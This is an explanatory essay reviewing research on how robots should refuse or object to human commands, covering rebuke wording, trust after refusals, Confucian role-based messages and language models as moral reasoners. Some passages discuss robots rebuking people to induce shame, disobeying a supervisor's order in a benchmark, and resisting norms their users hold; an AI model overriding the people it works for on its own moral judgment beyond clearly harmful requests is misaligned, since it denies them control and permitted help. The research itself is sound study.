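The second level arises because asking someone to do wrong is itself wrong. A robot can therefore object to the act, by saying it would be a bad robot if it did such a thing, or to the request, by saying the person is bad for asking. Objecting to the request puts far more blame on the person.

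In the wallet example, the student deserves little blame if she thinks the wallet is her own, and a robot that isn't sure whether she does should soften its reply or find out more. If she knows it is someone else's and other people are watching, a rebuke could strengthen the group's norm against snooping. It would also humiliate her, and the robot could lose standing if the onlookers took her side. A private rebuke would carry less risk, but it would also do less to strengthen the norm.

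This is more a plan for research than a working method. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems for moral reasoning cannot properly assess blame, intention or the seriousness of a violation. They also sketch an experiment that would vary the request, the reply, the participant's role, the robot's rank and the onlookers' rank. Even this simplified version has 72 combinations.

A robot that has some idea of how polite or blunt to be still needs a way to choose a sentence. Felix Gervits, Briggs and Scheutz proposed one in 2017. Their system first generates several candidate sentences. It then ranks them from best to worst on each criterion, such as politeness, with ties allowed. The robot's beliefs about the situation, its current goals and any "personality" its designers have given it determine how much weight each criterion gets. The system then merges the rankings according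 to those weights.

This example uses invented numbers. It has three candidates and two criteria, and merges the rankings by giving two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

| Candidate reply to the wallet request | Politeness | Clarity | Total if politeness counts triple | Total if clarity counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure about that?" | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| "I won't look in her wallet." | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
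| "You shouldn't ask me that!" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The robot would choose the question in a formal setting, where politeness might have triple weight, and the plain refusal in an emergency, where clarity might have triple weight. It would not choose the rebuke in either setting, although people in the Battleship experiments found a rebuke about right for this request. To choose it, the system would need another criterion that favours expressing disapproval, weighted more heavily for more severe requests. The original method did not cover severity or refusals.

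Briggs and colleagues call the choice of weights an open question. A robot might learn them from feedback, for example by giving politeness more weight after someone says "That was rude!" It might also infer what other people care about from how they speak in the same setting, though this assumes their manners are worth copying.

The method also assumes that the list contains wordings suitable for a robot, but a strategy that works between people may sound strange from a machine. Terran Mott studied this problem at Mines. *Confrontation and Cultivation* (Mott and Williams, 2023) first examined people's views of robots that respond to norm violations. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) then compared the politeness strategies that people use with one another. Participants expected a robot to adjust its politeness but not to copy human habits closely. They considered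 direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language.

That complicates the advice to choose the milder reply when in doubt. In the Battleship experiments, the mild reply was an indirect question and the direct reply was a rebuke, so participants could not choose a reply that was both direct and courteous. A reply like "I cannot look in her wallet, because it is private" might work better than either.

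### Does an explanation repair trust?

Most of these experiments measure reactions right after a robot refuses, but people in a working team have to keep working with it afterwards. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's trust throughout a firefighting computer game that lasted about twenty minutes. The player searches a building with a robot teammate and needs its help to put out some of the fires.

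Halfway through the game, the player called the robot and it did not come. It told 19 of the 38 participants only "I'm busy." It told the other 19 that it first had to help someone get out of the building. In both versions, it came back after 30 seconds and the game continued. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With an explanation |
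|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to limit the initial drop in trust. Its benefit appeared later, when trust returned almost to its earlier level in the group that heard it but only about halfway in the other group. Webb and colleagues suggest that people may react emotionally to a refusal at first and consider the reason afterwards. Collecting ratings only at the moment of refusal would have missed most of the effect.

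A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives less support. Overall trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size. On individual questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose with the explanation and fell without it.

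"I'm busy" is also a curt reply to someone in a burning building. The longer message was more informative, but it was also more polite and gave the robot an admirable motive. Any of these differences could have helped. A third group that received a polite message with no reason would have shown how much the reason itself contributed. The robot also refused only temporarily, because it had a more urgent task, so it never had to tell players that they had asked for something wrong.

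Webb and colleagues work at the universities of Bristol and Birmingham, and none lists an affiliation with Tufts or Mines. Their 27 references include no work by Briggs, Scheutz, Williams, Jackson or Mott. They came to study refusals through research on how people regain trust in a robot that has let them down.

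## How did the research change after its authors left Tufts?

In the Tufts system, a robot's role determined whose orders it had to follow. At Mines, Williams also began to use roles as a source of reasons why something is right or wrong. He worked on this with Ruchen Wen and with Qin Zhu, a specialist in engineering ethics and Chinese philosophy who was then at Mines.

### From prohibitions to roles

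Most researchers who build moral reasoning into robots have drawn on deontology, which judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules. Confucian role ethics instead begins with relationships. Someone is a daughter, a teacher or a friend to particular people, and each role comes with an idea of how to fill it well. In this view, people become good by observing how others fill their roles, reflecting on how they fill their own, and practising.

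Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, illustrate the difference between rule-based and role-based refusals with a request for help with cheating. The speaker can refuse by citing a rule, saying that cheating is wrong, or by citing a role, saying that the two are classmates and that a good classmate should not help with cheating. The role-based reply doesn't explain what is wrong with cheating, so the listener has to think about what classmates owe each other. Wen and colleagues thought this reflection might do more good in the long run, while a plain rule might have more effect immediately.

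In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) gave several reasons for choosing role ethics. Robots will occupy assigned places in human hierarchies, and Confucian writers discuss such relationships at length. Those writers also have a developed account of remonstration, the duty to object when someone else is about to do wrong. Williams and colleagues also wanted to balance a field dominated by Western theories, and had a political worry that those theories prize individual liberty over care for others. The political worry is the most disputable reason, since many deontologists would reply that duties to other people are central to their theory.

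A robot that reasoned this way would need a record of who has what relationship with whom, what roles it plays in those relationships, and which actions are benevolent in each role. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) introduced what they describe as the first computational approach to centre a robot's moral reasoning on such roles, though it also keeps moral norms. Briggs and colleagues, including Williams and Scheutz, had suggested a similar hybrid a year earlier, so the 2022 work extended the Tufts programme more than it broke with it.

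One objection to role ethics concerns roles that most people fill badly. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, considers a "simple" version of the theory, in which people should just be like others in the same role. On that version, an office robot whose human colleagues all falsify their expenses would be a good colleague if it helped them. Confucian texts do criticise people who fill their roles badly, but such criticism needs a standard beyond what most people in the role do. A hybrid system can take that standard from its norms, which is a good reason to keep them.

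It is also unclear whether a robot can be anyone's classmate or friend. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, the philosopher Alexis Elder points out that Confucians care about applying the names of roles correctly, so calling a machine a friend might be a mistake. Elder thinks it would be premature to rule out such roles for robots, because on some Confucian accounts being a person already depends on having roles. Even if robots can only play simplified versions of human roles, seeing how people respond may be useful.

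Elder was responding to *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), in which Zhu, Williams and colleagues argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to object when people propose to violate shared norms. They hope that people would feel shame when a trusted robot rebuked them, and would eventually learn to examine their own conduct without the robot.

Research on teaching suggests that robots may be poorly suited to causing the shame that Zhu and colleagues want. Elder describes students who revised their essays more when they believed the criticism came from a machine, and language learners who were more willing to make mistakes in front of a robot tutor. In both cases, the machine seems to have helped because people did not feel judged. The same may not hold for moral behavior, since these students were learning to write or speak. Elder also still thinks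 that shame can contribute to moral development under the right conditions.

### Do role-based messages change behaviour?

Williams told Mines Newsroom that the project was about how robots should reject inappropriate commands, but several of its main experiments tested reminders and advice instead of refusals.

Wen and colleagues ran four online experiments with 316 people in total. In a video, a Nao robot asked participants to count every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between the passages, one group heard only a thank-you and an instruction to continue. A second group heard that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data. A third heard that they were paid research participants, and that a good participant helps researchers by providing good data.

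Participants also filled in a questionnaire about doing paid work well, either between the robot's message and the second passage (Experiments 1 and 4) or after the second passage (Experiments 2 and 3). Participants in Experiments 1 and 2 had also filled it in at the start, so Wen and colleagues could measure changes in their answers. The table shows the Bayes factors for a difference between the three groups. Wen and colleagues treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

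| Change in | Experiment 1 (55 people) | Experiment 2 (48) | Experiment 3 (108) | Experiment 4 (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors | 0.485 | 0.303 | 0.110 | 15.138 |
| Time spent | 0.806 | 0.541 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Attitude, asked directly | 0.478 | 3.081 | – | – |
| Attitude, inferred from related beliefs | 0.770 | 0.194 | – | – |
| Perceived strength of the norm | 0.241 | 0.311 | – | – |
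| Intention to work well in future | 0.289 | 0.366 | – | – |

Only two of the sixteen results support an effect, and both favour the role-based message. In Experiment 4, people who heard it improved their counting more than the other groups did. In Experiment 2, those who heard it became more positive about careful work. Eight results are evidence against any effect, and six are inconclusive. Wen and colleagues predicted that the rule-based message would do best in such a short session, but none of the results supported that.

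Wen and colleagues suggest that the role-based message worked in Experiment 4 because the questionnaire let people reflect on their role before they started counting again. But participants in Experiment 1 had the same chance to reflect, and the message had no clear effect on their counting. Wen and colleagues point out that those participants had already seen the questionnaire before the first passage, which might have left less room for improvement. The smaller size of Experiment 1 or chance could also explain the difference. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their positive findings may be false.

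A robot's moral advice had no benefit when the temptation to cheat was stronger. In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues had 199 people roll a virtual die in private and report the first number. Reporting a five paid the most, 90 cents, and reporting a six paid nothing. Before the roll, a Nao robot in a video told some of them that cheating was morally wrong, others that it would make them a cheater, and others that a good member of their online work community would not cheat at other members' expense. The rest received no advice.

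If everyone had reported honestly, about 17 per cent of people would have claimed a five. The actual figures were 35 per cent without advice, 38 per cent with the rule, 43 per cent with the role-based message and 48 per cent with the warning about becoming a cheater. None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. The group that heard nothing from the robot claimed slightly fewer fives than the group given the rule, although Kim and colleagues call the rule relatively effective.

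The advice may have failed because it came from a robot. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) repeated the game with either a human or a Nao robot as the adviser. Role-based advice reduced cheating when the human gave it, but none of the robot's advice did.

The best result for role ethics came from an in-person experiment with a Pepper robot. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot’s advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) gave 61 students at George Mason University nine lottery tickets each for a chance to win a $50 gift card. Pepper then encouraged them to donate tickets to a fund for students in difficulty. It told some that helping people in need is morally right, and others that, as members of the student community, they had a responsibility to look after their friends. The median donation was four tickets after the first message and seven after the second.

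This is a large difference, but the evidence for it is fragile. The p-value was .048 on a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it, to well above the usual threshold of .05. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show that either message increased donations. And the role-based message also suggested that a friend of the listener might be among those in need, which could have led people to donate without any Confucian reasoning.

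### What should a robot advise in a dilemma?

Advice from robots raises a further problem if people hold robots and humans to different standards. Earlier research by Bertram Malle, Scheutz and others used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by diverting a vehicle towards one other person. Participants tended to blame a robot more than a human for failing to act. A robot advising a human could therefore recommend either what people expect of robots or what they expect of humans.

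In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) tested this with a written story. A repairman in a coal mine can divert a runaway train, which would save four miners and kill one. He asks his assistant, a human in some versions and a robot in others, for an opinion. The assistant recommends either diverting the train or leaving it on its track.

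| Average rating | Human, switch | Human, don't switch | Robot, switch | Robot, don't switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the advice (0 to 10) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

Overall, people blamed the robot more than the human (Bayes factor 122.4). They also trusted advisers who recommended switching much more than those who recommended doing nothing (Bayes factor 6340). Starr and colleagues conclude that a robot makes a better impression if it recommends what people would expect the robot itself to do.

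That conclusion goes a little beyond the results. The evidence that people blamed the robot more for one recommendation than the other was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.35. Human advisers also earned more trust by recommending the switch, so participants may have preferred the advice they considered right, whoever gave it. Starr and colleagues partly accept this point, suggesting that people sympathise with someone who cannot bring himself to sacrifice a miner, but not with someone who only gives advice.

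Of the 370 people who read about a robot, Starr and colleagues excluded the 38.9 per cent who wrote that a robot was not a meaningful target of blame. The ratings therefore come from people who already accept that a robot can deserve blame. Starr and colleagues add that the advice people like may not be the most ethical.

### Can a language model choose the words?

In their 2021 joint paper on why robots should say "no," Briggs and colleagues also argued that because people are so sensitive to the wording of a refusal, robots should not rely purely on neural text generation. Systems of this kind, such as the paper's example, the language model GPT-3, produce sentences from patterns learned from other text. They have no explicit model of how a listener will interpret a sentence, or of how that interpretation might affect the listener's norms.

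Williams and colleagues had already made a broader version of this argument in *The Confucian Matador*, where they called the method "fabrication by imitation". A model that learns only to predict text will produce what is likely, whether or not it is true. They accepted that this can work well for a restaurant's chatbot, where the worst outcome is usually an annoyed customer, but in medicine a wrong answer could kill someone. They considered every setting potentially dangerous for a talking robot because people find robots persuasive. Their evidence for this included the studies of clarifying questions.

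Since then, developers have also begun training language models on people's judgements of their replies, which gives the models some sensitivity to how people will react. The models may also be better than hand-written rules at detecting a theft when the thief avoids the word "steal", because they might infer it from the context. But a designer cannot inspect this implicit sensitivity as they could a list of forbidden actions, and a model's fluent explanation of a decision may not be the real reason for it.

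Williams has since accepted a limited use for language models. In *Scarecrows in Oz* (2024), Williams, Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues argue that researchers can use them as temporary stand-ins for unfinished parts of a robot's software, much as an experimenter sometimes controls a robot from another room. But they think putting the models directly in charge of robots might be unsuitable for reasons of ethics, safety and control, and they expect that researchers will eventually have to replace or supplement at least some of the stand-ins. Wen's 2024 paper gives a language model a more central role, with GPT-4 as a moral reasoner for rejecting commands.

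Industry has gone further with Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind announced in March 2025. It builds on the company's Gemini model and turns instructions and camera images into movements. The model is the core of the system, and the practical question is what checks to put around it. The 2021 warning was about *purely* neural generation, so it doesn't rule out a model with such checks. For example, a language model could propose several refusals, and a separate component could reject any that implied a willingness to comply.

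A robot can also learn when to refuse through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, instead of using a language model. The *Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark* (2025) compares agents trained this way with simple rules such as always complying. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can obey, refuse while expressing concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Limiting the robot to a few kinds of reply makes it less flexible, but researchers can test how people react to each kind before a robot uses it.

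### Whose norms does a robot enforce?

In the experiments on refusals, the norms against robots helping people steal or snoop in a wallet were easy to accept. Williams's later work pays more attention to who decides the norms. His book *Degrees of Freedom: On Robotics and Social Justice*, which MIT Press published in 2025, is about the power that robots and their designers have over other people, and the responsibility that comes with it.

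In the counting experiments, a robot reminded online workers, who were paid about a dollar for five minutes, that they ought to work carefully. Wen and colleagues defend the reminder by arguing that many such workers already hold that standard. But they recognise that a company could use the same technique to push its staff to overwork, and that a government could use it to encourage compliance with unjust laws. The role-based version may be especially easy to misuse, since an employer usually has a lot of influence over what counts as a good employee.

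In a 2026 paper, Williams and Yifei Zhu, a doctoral candidate in robotics at Mines, argue that Confucian role ethics avoids the troubling history of deontology but has strictly patriarchal origins of its own. They propose a feminist approach to avoid those problems, and call their paper a first step. This is a change from 2020, when Williams and colleagues counted role ethics' focus on hierarchical roles among its main attractions.

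One serious objection to designing robots that resist unjust norms is that they would enforce their designers' politics, and nobody chose roboticists to decide such questions. The problem is worse if the people who live with the robot disagree with its designers. But a robot that stays silent isn't neutral either, if people take its silence for approval. Wen and colleagues suggest that designers should work with the communities that will use a robot to learn what they value, and they oppose having the robot guess someone's culture. Consultation would help with ordinary disagreements, but it does not settle what to do when most of a community supports a norm that harms some of its members.

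### Briggs and the causes that did not happen

Briggs moved towards cognitive science. At the Naval Research Laboratory, he joined Sangeet Khemlani, Paul Bello and others in studying how people reason about omissions, such as when someone says that a plant died because nobody watered it. Such claims are puzzling because the supposed cause is something that did not happen.

In *Mental Models and Omissive Causation* (2018), Khemlani, Wasylyshyn, Briggs and Bello propose that people understand claims about the effects of omissions by simulating possibilities. If not watering a plant causes it to die, then an unwatered plant that survives is impossible. If not locking a door only enables a burglary, then an unlocked door without a burglary is still possible. According to the theory, people usually start with a single possibility, such as the unwatered plant dying, and think of the others only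 if they deliberate. The theory predicts that people can still distinguish omissions that cause an outcome from those that only enable it. Four experiments supported the theory's predictions.

This is a theory of human reasoning, and its authors do not present it as explaining how robots should refuse orders. Briggs has continued to study refusals separately, most recently in the 2025 study with Hanson and colleagues about orders that are both wrong and hard to carry out.
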